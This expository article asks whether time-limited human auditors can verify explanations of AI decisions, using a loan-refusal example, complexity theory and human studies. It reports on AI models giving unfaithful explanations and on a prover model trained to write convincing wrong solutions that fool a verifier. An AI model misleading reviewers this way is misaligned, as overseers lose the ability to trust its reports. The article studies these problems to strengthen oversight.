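# Whether bounded human auditors can verify explanations of AI model decisions

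## What a reviewer is asked to verify

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help make decisions about people, and many of these systems give an explanation with each output. Verifying an explanation means establishing that it is true, not just finding it convincing. The *reviewer*, or auditor, must do this and then accept or reject the claim. Reviewers have minutes rather than days, and they cannot read the millions of numbers inside a modern model. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak party can check the claims of a much stronger one. Their results are directly relevant to reviewers, but they apply only to precisely stated claims, and explanations are seldom stated precisely.

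### One refusal, three claims

A bank's model might refuse a loan and give the explanation "low income and two missed payments". A reader can read this as any of three claims. The first, *correctness*, is that the refusal is right under the bank's lending policy. The second, *sufficiency*, is that those two features are enough to make this model refuse, whatever else the applicant's file contains. The third, *reliance*, is that the model actually used those two features to reach this refusal.

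Suppose the policy is to refuse anyone who earns under €20,000 and missed two or more payments in the past year, unless a guarantor signs. The applicant earns €18,000 and missed two payments. Three invented models, all of which refuse her, show how the claims differ.

A *postcode model* refuses everyone from certain postcodes and approves everyone else. The applicant lives in one of those postcodes and has no guarantor. Refusing her is correct under the policy. But the model approves someone two streets away with the same income and the same missed payments, so those two features don't determine its decision, and the model never used them.

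A *two-step model* checks the postcode first and, if it finds a match, refuses the applicant and stops. It then refuses any remaining applicants who have low income and two missed payments. This time she has a guarantor, which the model ignores, so the refusal breaks the policy. Low income and two missed payments are sufficient for a refusal, because the model refuses anyone who has both at one step or the other. But it refused her at the postcode step, before reading her income.

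A *scorecard* starts at 100 points, subtracts 30 for low income and 25 for two missed payments, adds 20 for five years with the same employer, and approves at 60 or more. The applicant again has a guarantor, but she changed jobs last year, so she scores 45. The model plainly relied on her low income and missed payments. Those two features do not suffice for a refusal, since five years in the same job would have raised her score to 65. The refusal is also wrong, because she has a guarantor.

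If the applicant in the postcode model has a guarantor too, all three claims are false, but the wording of the explanation does not change.

The claims also require different evidence. To check correctness, the reviewer needs only the policy and the applicant's documents, not the model. Sufficiency concerns what the model would do with other applicants, so somebody must run it on them or analyse its code. Reliance is harder still to check because outputs alone cannot settle it. Two models can give the same output for every possible input while the reliance claim is true of only one of them. If the two-step model's steps are reversed, for example, every applicant gets the same answer as before, but the program now refuses this applicant because of her income and missed payments and never checks her postcode.

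The EU AI Act provides for review of this kind in two places, both available in consolidated form on the European Commission's website. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly and override it (*Article 14*), and a person adversely affected by a decision may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements (*Article 86*). Under the European Union's 2026 amending regulation, the oversight duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. The right to an explanation is not in the postponed sections, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only Annex III systems, and the rules for classifying those systems also start on 2 December 2027. The official texts do not make clear what effect the right has before that date.

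### Plausible, faithful and supporting explanations

A *plausible* explanation convinces its reader, while a *faithful* one correctly describes how the model behaves or how it reached its output. In the loan case, faithfulness therefore concerns sufficiency and reliance, and an explanation can be entirely faithful even when the model refuses loans to people who should get them.

Plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a largely theoretical paper on how a person might question a large language model (LLM) before accepting its answer, draws on several earlier findings to this effect. Agarwal and colleagues (2024) argued that a model's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached that answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its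 answer, can omit factors that biased the result. According to Jin and colleagues (2025), explanations tuned to be plausible may even mislead users.

Explanations from separate software have their own problems, which *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, a post in the newsletter *Burden of Proof*, describes by type. LIME and the general-purpose form of SHAP, two popular tools, vary the input many times, record the model's outputs, and fit a simpler model to the results. The bar chart that the user sees describes the simpler model. In the post's medical example, the chart names two biomarkers as the main reasons for a patient's risk score, but the real model combines them with the patient's age. If the tool sampled that combination too sparsely, the chart leaves out age without any sign that something is missing.

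Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. They describe the real model, but only at a single point. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* cites work by Kindermans and colleagues (2017) in which shifting all inputs by a constant dramatically changed some of these explanations without affecting the predictions. Attention maps show weights that many language models compute as they process a text. A large weight doesn't show which way a feature pushed the output, so a reviewer of a loan file could mistake a point in the applicant's favour for a reason to refuse her. The post also reports that Liu and colleagues (2022) found violations of faithfulness at rates of 28 to 48% for raw attention, but only single-digit rates for variants that also use gradients.

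The reviewer cannot tell from either property whether ten minutes will be enough. An explanation is *supporting* if the reviewer can use it to establish the conclusion in the time available, so whether it is supporting always depends on the particular claim and the particular reader. A model's full code is as faithful as an explanation can be, but it supports nothing for a reader who cannot get through it. The postcode model's six-word explanation is false as an account of the model, but with a payslip, the payment record and the empty guarantor form attached, it is enough for the reviewer to establish that the refusal was right.

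Zhang and colleagues build on this possibility, which they call verifiability without transparency, in which the user checks the claim's consequences, or an argument for it, and never sees the model's internal state. The approach suits claims about correctness but does not cover claims about reliance, which concern that internal state. The claim must also be definitely true or false, so a policy of refusing "imprudent" applicants would have to be more exact before anyone could verify a refusal under it.

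### Prover, verifier and budget

The theory of interactive proofs, which Zhang and colleagues trace to Goldwasser and colleagues (1989), has two roles. The *prover* supplies evidence for a claim, and the *verifier*, a weaker party, checks the evidence and decides whether to accept the claim. In the loan case, the prover is the model or the bank's explanation software, and the verifier is the reviewer. In the theory, the prover may be dishonest and usually has unlimited computing power.

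A *certificate* is evidence that establishes a claim once the verifier has checked it. The payslip, payment record and guarantor form are a certificate for the correctness of a refusal, provided that the documents are genuine. Often no such complete evidence is at hand, and the verifier has to settle for a procedure with a known chance of error. Two properties describe how good the procedure is:

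- *Soundness*: the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a stated small probability, whatever the prover says.
- *Completeness*: the verifier accepts a true claim, honestly argued, with at least a stated high probability.

Zhang and colleagues certify a review only if the reviewer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ (soundness) and a true one with probability at least 1 − γ (completeness). With δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, a false claim has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, and a true one has at least a 90% chance. Both conditions are needed because a reviewer could be perfectly sound by rejecting every claim, or perfectly complete by accepting every claim.

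Soundness must hold whatever the prover says, so it is a stronger requirement than good average accuracy. Suppose a reviewer judges 95 of 100 explanations correctly, and all five mistakes involve long, confident explanations. A prover that can write such explanations at will can repeatedly get false claims accepted. The same applies to automated checkers. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that LLM judges agree well with human preferences overall, but favour answers because of their position, their length or because the judge wrote them itself.

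A sound procedure needs checks that expose a false claim with some known probability, and choosing what to check at random is one way to get them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a conference organiser reviews an LLM's claim that a schedule, which must meet J requirements, has no conflicts. If the organiser picks one requirement uniformly at random and checks it against fixed records, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever the LLM writes.

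Classical theory also assumes that the verifier carries out every check without error, but people make mistakes. The same paper therefore allows for both a person misjudging a check and an honest LLM answering a fair question badly, and it bounds the two kinds of failure separately.

A reviewer also has limited time. The *budget* is the number of checks a reviewer can carry out in that time. A check is one small act with a clear result, such as comparing the income in the file with the payslip, or running the model on one altered application and reading the output. For example, a ten-minute review at 20 seconds per check gives a budget of 30. These figures are illustrative; real speed depends on the material and the reviewer.

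In the loan case, the reviewer can check correctness by comparing the income, the missed payments and the guarantor form with the policy, which leaves most of the budget unused. Checking sufficiency by trying every case would exceed the budget. Even if the file has only 20 other features, each a yes or no, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to fill in the rest of the application. At 20 seconds each, trying them all would take about 243 days of nonstop work, and 30 trials would cover about 0.003% of them.

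### Why "yes" and "no" need different evidence

A computer could run through a million applications quickly, but 100 yes-or-no features allow about 10³⁰ possible applications, too many for any computer to check. Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with the size of the input, which here means the number of features and the size of the model. Below, "fast" and "short" mean that the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, which theorists call *polynomial* growth.

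**P** contains the questions that a program can answer quickly. If the model runs quickly, "Does the model refuse this applicant?" is one of them, because a program can run the model on the application and check the output.

**NP** is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. One example is "Does the model approve anyone with low income and two missed payments?" The certificate for "yes" is one such person's application. Finding it may take a very long search, but anyone who receives it can check it by running the model once.

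**coNP** is the counterpart of NP in which every "no" has a short certificate. The sufficiency claim belongs to this class. Take the question "Do low income and two missed payments always force a refusal?" A single approved applicant who has both proves that the answer is "no". For a "yes", there is in general no known certificate that is both short and quick to check.

A reviewer can confirm that a case exists by checking one example, but confirming that no case exists requires ruling out every candidate. Showing the reviewer a few thousand refusals leaves the other candidates unchecked. Most complexity theorists believe that some claims in coNP have no short certificates, though nobody has proved it.

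This rule holds usually, not always, because a simple model can make it easy to establish that no case exists. On the scorecard above, anyone with low income and two missed payments can score at most 100 − 30 − 25 + 20 = 65 points, which is enough for approval, so the sufficiency claim fails. If the bonus for long employment were 10 points, the maximum would be 55, and this one sum would prove that the model refuses everyone with those two features. The reviewer can take this shortcut because of the model's structure, which is seldom possible with a large neural network.

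Questions at the **second level of the polynomial hierarchy** combine "is there" with "for every", as in "Is there an A such that, for every B, some quickly checkable condition holds?" An example is "Do any three features in this file force the refusal by themselves?" Somebody can answer "yes" by naming the three, but the reviewer must still check that they force the refusal whatever values the other features take, which is a coNP question. Theorists write Σ₂ᵖ for questions of this form and Π₂ᵖ for the reverse, which start with "for every A, is there a B".

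**PSPACE** contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose an applicant and a bank take turns submitting documents in an appeal, for as many rounds as there are features in the file, and a fixed rule then decides the loan. The applicant can win whatever the bank submits if there is a first document such that, for every reply, there is a second document such that, for every further reply, and so on to the last round, the rule grants the loan. A program can check this by playing out one sequence of documents at a time and reusing its memory, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

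Each class in this list contains those before it, except that neither NP nor coNP is known to contain the other. Nobody has proved even that P and PSPACE differ, so claims about what is hard in this field nearly always rest on a widely believed conjecture.

Complexity theory measures how checking time grows with the size of the input, but a human reviewer has a fixed amount of time. A certificate that takes n² steps to check counts as short in complexity theory, yet for a file with n = 100 features that is 10,000 steps, or about 56 hours at 20 seconds each. For a reviewer with ten minutes, either a program must do most of the checking or the certificate must be far shorter than the theory requires.

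## How fast and how accurately people check explanations

The illustrative budget of 30 checks assumes that a reviewer takes 20 seconds per check and makes no mistakes. Researchers have measured speed and accuracy in experiments, mostly on tasks much simpler than reviewing a loan file.

### The time one check takes

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online and gave each 10 or 12 puzzles about fictional aliens. Each puzzle consisted of some observations (for example, that it is the weekend and the alien is coughing), a recommended meal, and the rules from which an AI system had supposedly derived the recommendation. Participants judged whether the meal was consistent with the observations and the rules. It was consistent half the time. Because the aliens were fictional, the answer depended only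 on the text. A second version used medicines instead of food, to test whether a more serious subject made a difference.

The rules were written as a *decision set*, a list in which each line gives conditions and the outputs that follow from them. The researchers wrote these lists by hand so they could vary one feature at a time. They changed the number of lines, the number of terms in each line's conclusion, and how often a condition recurred. They also introduced new concepts. For example, one line might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and later lines would use "windy".

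A follow-up with 900 people, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* by Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), kept this design and added two tasks. In the *simulation* task, participants worked out for themselves what the rules recommended. In the *counterfactual* task, they decided whether changing one observation would change the answer. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on response time, counting only correct answers. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions.

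| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 to 3.8 s | +1.0 to 1.2 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.3 to 1.7 s | +1.6 to 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +4.6 to 8.4 s | +5.9 to 6.0 s |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.1 to 2.4 s | +0.9 to 1.9 s |
| Concepts spelled out in place instead of defined separately | −11.8 to −15.3 s | −7.9 to −13.0 s |

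In both studies, each new concept slowed people more than each extra line or repetition did. Repetition had little effect, and the effect was statistically significant only in the food version of the first study. The effect of length is less certain, because an extra line added about three times as much time in the first study as in the second. The second study's estimates average over three tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

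In the first study, lengthening a rule set from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds. Checking one decision against ten lines therefore took longer than the 20 seconds assumed for a whole check, and at that pace a reviewer would finish at most 22 such checks in ten minutes. The second study's estimates imply that the same increase in length adds only 8 or 9 seconds.

Participants were faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time than when the rules defined a concept once and then reused its name, which is the opposite of what both teams had expected. So "two missed payments in the past year" should be quicker to check than "poor payment record" with a definition further up the page. The finding may not hold for terms that a reviewer already knows. Both papers cite Miller (1956), who argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory and that one item can bundle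 several smaller ones, as "CIA" bundles three letters. But "CIA" is familiar, and participants had only just read what "windy" meant for the aliens. A loan officer who sees the same defined term in every file might well come to benefit from it, but neither study tested this.

Few of the changes significantly affected accuracy in the first study, and none did in the second. But Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder puzzles mostly took longer instead of producing more mistakes. When the researchers asked people in pilot studies to answer quickly or within a time limit, accuracy was much lower because people preferred to guess as time ran out. A reviewer with ten minutes is closer to the pilot participants, so some of the changes that added seconds in the table would cause more errors instead.

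The figures also come only from people who could already do the task. Both teams dropped participants who failed the practice questions and a few who spent a very long time on a single question. That left 452 of the 600 people in the first study and 367 of the 900 in the second.

Counterfactual questions were the hardest. They took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and the odds of a correct answer were between 18% and 69% of the odds for simulation, depending on the experiment. Sufficiency claims raise counterfactual questions. A reviewer who must work out the answer from a written description of the model will be slower and wrong more often than one who can run the model on an altered application and read the output.

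Participants in these tasks did not have to judge whether the stated rules were the ones the model used. Refusing an applicant with low income and two missed payments is consistent with the rule "refuse anyone with low income and two missed payments", even if the decision came from the postcode model, which never looks at either feature. A participant who answered "consistent" would be right but would have learned nothing about the model. The experiments measure the speed and accuracy of one elementary step in a review, and establishing a claim about correctness, sufficiency or reliance takes further steps.

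### When an explanation makes checking easier

Experiments on a separate question, whether explanations help people make better decisions, seem to conflict. Fok and Weld (2023) proposed a way to reconcile them in *In Search of Verifiability*. In their view, when an AI system makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision, an explanation improves the decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify that the recommendation is right.

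Their standard of success is *complementary performance*, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. A short calculation shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and the person working alone is right with probability *h*, whether or not the AI has made a mistake. If the explanation lets the person recognise every right and every wrong recommendation, they can accept the right ones and solve the remaining cases themselves. Together they are right with probability

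*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*.

In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time still raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and another's from 50% to 55%, provided they check its recommendations perfectly. If the AI and the person are each right 80% of the time, together they reach 96% with perfect checking. Their accuracy falls to 88% if the person accepts half of the wrong recommendations. If the person accepts all of them, it falls to 80%, the same as for the AI alone, so an explanation that persuades people without helping them catch mistakes doesn't improve on the AI's accuracy.

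Maze solving, which Vasconcelos and colleagues studied, is Fok and Weld's clearest positive case. In Fok and Weld's version of the task, the AI answers whether a maze has a route from entrance to exit and highlights the route. The person can then follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall, instead of having to solve the maze or trust the answer. The route is a certificate of the kind that defines NP, and it has the same limitation, since a line that crosses a wall doesn't show that the maze has no route. Fok and Weld also infer from the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues that an explanation can improve decisions without making verification complete, if it makes verification easy enough.

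They then suggest a harder task in which the AI must name the nearest of three exits. They conjecture that a path to the chosen exit would not help, but that the shortest paths to all three would. The second part assumes the person knows that each path drawn is the shortest way to its exit. A person can compare the three paths, but confirming that each is the shortest requires ruling out every other route, so in a large maze the person would have to trust whoever drew them.

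To test their argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 combinations of study and task from earlier research. They judged that the explanation enabled verification in five of them, including the maze task and two factual question-answering tasks. All five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and AI together did better than either alone. Only three of the other 24 did, and those three also showed it when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. Most of the 24, which included a lending task, used feature-importance explanations, which show how much each input counted towards the output.

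This perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations enabled verification, after the results were published. The successful cases also differ from the others in the task as well as the explanation. A person can confirm immediately that a maze route or a quiz answer is right, but nobody can confirm today that a defendant will reoffend next year. Some of the failures may therefore come from tasks in which no explanation could have helped, as Fok and Weld acknowledge.

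Their comparison of two uses of highlighted text is more persuasive because the form of the explanation stays the same. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise is not enough to confirm that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. The highlighting might correctly identify the words that led the model to a wrong answer, and a reader who looks only at those words will accept that answer.

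An explanation can also help by exposing a bad reason, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld argue that this rarely improves decisions, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, and a recommendation based on a bad reason may still be right. Even a reviewer who spots the bad reason must then solve the case from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

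The psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, whom Fok and Weld cite, similarly found that whether a group adopts a member's correct answer depends on whether that member can demonstrate it. The group must agree on the terms and rules and have enough information to settle the question. The other members must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has it needs the ability, motivation and time to show it to them. A refusal under the bank's written policy can meet these conditions, but a prediction that the applicant will default cannot, because one of two applicants with identical files may repay while the other defaults.

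Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets people verify the answer. This conclusion holds for claims about correctness but not for claims about sufficiency or reliance, and they expressly exclude model audits from their argument.

Speed is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps. According to Zhang and colleagues, Si and colleagues (2024) found that explanations from a large language model made fact-checkers more efficient but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers. This fits Fok and Weld's argument if the explanations made the answers easier to believe without giving fact-checkers an independent way to check them.

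Other assistance tries to make people think before they accept an answer. Zhang and colleagues cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that such *cognitive forcing* reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations alone did. They also cite an exploratory study of graduate admissions by Ma and colleagues (2025), in which people who discussed each case with a language model relied on the AI more appropriately and made better decisions. Such methods take more effort and often more time, so a reviewer with ten minutes would have to skip some checks to use them.

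### Training a model to write solutions people can check

If checkable explanations are what help, developers could train models to produce them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. By *legibility* they mean how clear and easy to check a solution is. The prover was a language model that wrote out solutions step by step, and the verifier was a much smaller model, in the main experiment about a thousandth of the prover's size. Training went in rounds:

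1. The researchers trained the verifier on a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so that it learned to give correct ones higher scores.
2. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for each output. They assigned it one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.
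3. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, returned both models to their starting points, and began the next round.

In the version that worked best, the reward depended on how a solution's score compared with the average for the same problem and role. A solution at or below the average got −1. A solution above the average gained the difference between the two scores if its correctness matched the role, and lost that amount if it didn't. The prover could therefore do well only by being convincing and by being right or wrong as its role required.

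Kirchner and colleagues proved that an idealised form of this game has a stable outcome exactly when the verifier is perfectly sound and the helpful prover is perfectly complete. The proof assumes that the prover can implement any deterministic function from problems to solutions, which no real language model can do. They could test the trained verifiers only against a limited set of adversarial provers. Those provers needed more and more training to fool the verifier as the rounds went on, so the verifier improved but fell short of soundness.

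To see whether solutions that suited a small model also suited people, the researchers asked 75 human raters to judge them. Each rater had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The researchers excluded four raters who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

A prover trained only for correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Raters judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than those the model wrote before this training. The decline was worst on problems the model could not reliably solve, where a human check is most useful.

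Over successive rounds of prover-verifier training, raters became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* reported that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained for correctness alone. The method made the model much better at maths, but by the end of training the helpful prover's solutions were only about as easy for people to check as those the model had written at the start.

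The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. In a smaller pilot with design flaws, raters judged the deliberately incorrect solutions less accurately as training went on, although the verifier, which had trained on such solutions, became harder to fool.

In another experiment, the researchers dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier, to test whether rewarding persuasion is enough. The verifier again became somewhat harder to fool, but human accuracy did not change significantly between rounds. These results are weak evidence either way because they come from the same flawed pilot, in which ten raters saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired.

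The verifier's size also mattered. When it was ten times smaller than in the main experiment, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. When it was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust, and the solutions were again hard to read. Developers can choose a size between these extremes, but a small model is only a stand-in for the people who will read the solutions, whose ability developers don't control.

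The method also needs problems with known answers, because both rewards depend on whether a solution is correct. A bank could get these answers for its lending policy by having staff label past cases. They would be much harder to get for questions that nobody can answer reliably, where help with checking would be most useful. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility from an account of how the model reached its answer, so their training provides no evidence about reliance.

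They suggested that the loss of accuracy might disappear if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for the reader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries this. The researchers first train a solver for correctness and leave it unchanged, then train a *translator* to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker model can check them. They report better legibility with no loss of accuracy. But they assessed legibility only qualitatively and left studies with human readers to future work, so we don't yet know whether people check these translations any better. A translation is also one step further from the solver's own reasoning than the original solution is.

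### Giving each judge one step

One person may not be able to check a long argument in ten minutes, so another approach is to divide it among several people. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

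When a different judge checks each step of an argument, small error rates can add up. Suppose an argument has ten valid steps and each judge wrongly objects 5% of the time, independently of the others. If one objection is enough to reject the argument, the group will reject it about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Requiring more than one objection would prevent many of these rejections, but it could also let through an argument with one bad step, because only one judge sees that step. Someone who reads the whole argument has other chances to catch the mistake, such as noticing that the conclusion is absurd.

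Dividing the work can still help if each step becomes much easier to judge, and models may be able to make the steps easier. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Such a critique points the reader to a particular place in the text, where checking one possible flaw may take seconds.

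## Short certificates for a single decision

If a bank says that two facts about an applicant are enough for a refusal, it is claiming that every applicant who shares those facts would be refused. Whether a reviewer can check a claim like this in ten minutes depends on how many facts the bank has to name and how much work it takes to confirm that they are enough.

### How many features a decision needs

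Let *f* be a model that turns a list of features into a decision, and let *x* be one applicant's file. A set *S* of features is a *sufficient reason* for the decision *f*(*x*) if

*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible file *z* that has the same values as *x* on *S*.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calls each way of filling in the other features a *completion*. *S* is a sufficient reason if every completion gets the same decision. The whole file is always a sufficient reason, because its only completion is itself.

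Explanations should be shorter than the file, but "as short as possible" has two meanings. The two-step model refuses everyone from certain postcodes and then anyone with low income and two missed payments. For an applicant with all three features, the postcode alone is a sufficient reason. So are low income and missed payments together, and neither of those two can be dropped. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) call a sufficient set *subset-minimal* if no smaller part of it is sufficient, and *cardinally minimal* if no other sufficient set has fewer features. Both sets are subset-minimal, but only the postcode is cardinally minimal. Some researchers use "sufficient reason" only for subset-minimal sets. Darwiche and Ji (2022) point out in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* that these are also called "PI explanations" and "abductive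 explanations".

Three simple rules with yes-or-no features show how much the size of the smallest certificate can vary. An AND rule says "yes" only if every feature is "yes". A majority rule gives the value that more than half of the features have. A parity rule says "yes" if the number of "yes" features is odd.

| Rule | Decision | Smallest sufficient reason | Time to confirm the values, at 20 seconds each |
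|---|---|---|---|
| AND of 20 features | No | 1 feature | 20 s |
| AND of 20 features | Yes | 20 features | 6 min 40 s |
| Majority of 21 features | Either | 11 features | 3 min 40 s |
| Parity of 20 features | Either | 20 features | 6 min 40 s |

When a rule requires every condition to hold, one failed condition is enough to prove a "no", but an explanation of a "yes" must cover all the conditions. In a majority vote of 21, 11 matching votes prove the result, but ten do not, because the other 11 could all go the other way. Under parity, changing any single feature reverses the decision, so an explanation must include every feature.

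The rule and the file determine these minimum lengths, so a better-written explanation cannot reduce them. A writer could describe an applicant who meets all 20 conditions with the single feature "fully compliant", but the reviewer would still have to check all 20 conditions to confirm it. A lender with 40 conditions for approval can justify any refusal with one fact, but justifying an approval takes 40 checks, or more than 13 minutes, which exceeds the reviewer's budget.

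A reviewer can also show that an explanation is too short. Bassan and colleagues call a set of features a *contrastive reason* if changing them can change the decision. Every sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive reason. So if a reviewer finds six features that each reverse the decision when changed alone, no explanation with only five features can be sufficient.

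### Checking that a reason is sufficient

An explanation of this kind needs a sufficient reason that is short and that someone can check quickly. A sufficient reason always exists, because the whole file is one. Whether a short one exists depends on the rule, as in the examples above. Checking was easy in those examples only because the reader knew the rule.

Suppose instead that the model is a neural network with 20 yes-or-no features, and the explanation names five of them. An auditor can confirm the values of those five in under two minutes. Confirming that they force the decision by trying all 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of values for the other 15 features would take more than seven days at 20 seconds each. A program that runs the model 1,000 times a second would need 33 seconds, but no program could check a file with 100 features this way.

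Some models allow a much faster check. In a decision tree, a program can follow every path compatible with the five named values and look for one that ends in a different decision. According to *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022), this takes time proportional to the size of the tree. A reviewer could check a tree with about two dozen endpoints by hand. For a linear model, such as the scorecard, the check only requires giving every unnamed feature its least favourable value and adding up the points once.

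Barceló and colleagues worked out the complexity of this check and of three related questions. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is in the class and a fast method for it would give fast methods for every other problem in it. #P is the counting version of NP, and its complete problems are at least as hard as NP's.

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
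| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most *k* features change the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| How many completions get a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The proof of the coNP result for networks uses the fact that their units can imitate logic gates. Each unit in these networks computes max(0, *t*), where *t* is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. For inputs that are 0 or 1, max(0, 1 − *a*) computes NOT, and max(0, *a*₁ + … + *a*ₘ − (*m* − 1)) computes AND, since it equals 1 only if all *m* inputs are 1. These two gates are enough to build any logical formula.

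Now take any formula φ over the yes-or-no features *y* in the rest of the file, and build a network that refuses an applicant exactly when this condition holds:

low income AND (missed payments OR φ(*y*)).

The network refuses every applicant with low income and missed payments, whatever φ is. It refuses a low-income applicant without missed payments only if φ(*y*) is true. Low income alone is therefore a sufficient reason for refusing an applicant who has both exactly when φ is true for every possible *y*. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, and the network is not much larger than the formula, so a fast general method for checking sufficient reasons would solve every problem in coNP quickly.

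This result concerns the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. A particular bank's network may still be easy to check, but nobody should expect a tool that works quickly on all networks. Bassan and colleagues report similar hardness results for tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees, so a model made of easily checked parts can be hard to check. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) extends the Σ₂ᵖ result to networks whose inputs are continuous quantities, such as income in euros.

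Finding the smallest reason is a problem for whoever writes the explanation. In a decision tree, the writer can start with the whole file and drop features one at a time for as long as the rest remain sufficient. The result is subset-minimal but may not be the smallest. In the two-step model, a writer who drops the postcode first ends up with two features instead of one. A longer reason does the reviewer little harm if it still fits the budget, and it is a much less serious problem than an explanation whose sufficiency nobody can check.

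### Testing random completions

A reviewer who cannot check every completion can check a random sample, but the claim must then be weaker. *S* is a *δ-sufficient reason* if a random completion gets the same decision as the applicant with probability at least δ. When δ = 1 and every completion has nonzero probability, this is the original definition.

Suppose the reviewer uses the whole budget on 30 independent random completions and the decision never changes. If a proportion *p* of completions would change it, the chance of no change in 30 draws is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 9.5%. The reviewer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 9.5% of completions change the decision.

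In the network with 15 unnamed features, a 9.5% bound still allows up to about 3,100 exceptions among the 32,768 possible applicants. If there is only one exception, the reviewer has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean draws, or about an hour and 40 minutes by hand, so a program would have to run them.

The test can also reject honest explanations. If the reviewer allows no changes, an explanation that holds for 95% of completions passes only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). In interactive-proof terms, the rule has reasonable soundness but poor completeness for claims of this strength. It also loses its soundness if the writer can keep resubmitting. A false explanation with a 10% rate of change passes one test about 4% of the time, but at least one of 100 such explanations will pass almost 99% of the time.

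The bound also depends on where the completions come from. Filling in each feature by coin toss produces many applicants who could not exist, and the decision may change much more often among real applicants. Drawing from past files avoids this, but only past applicants who match on every feature in *S* count as completions, and there may be few of them.

When the claim is weakened, adding a true fact can make an explanation worse. For example, a model might approve only people who have both five years in the same job and no missed payments. It refuses an applicant who has the five years but missed some payments. If all four combinations are equally likely, a random applicant has a 75% chance of refusal. Adding her long employment to the explanation lowers that chance to 50%, and only adding the missed payments raises it to 100%. Dropping features one at a time therefore no longer reliably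 finds a subset-minimal reason. Bassan and colleagues report that finding one is NP-hard even for a decision tree.

Deciding whether a small δ-sufficient set exists is harder still for general circuits. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, proved that this problem is complete for NP^PP, a class whose problems combine a search, here for the set, with an exact comparison, here of how many completions preserve the decision and how many change it. Random sampling can replace the exact count if the test only has to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that fall clearly short of it. The search remains hard, because unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set much closer in size to the smallest than the full list of features. This suits a split between prover and verifier, in which the prover searches for a set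 for as long as necessary and a program then tests it by sampling.

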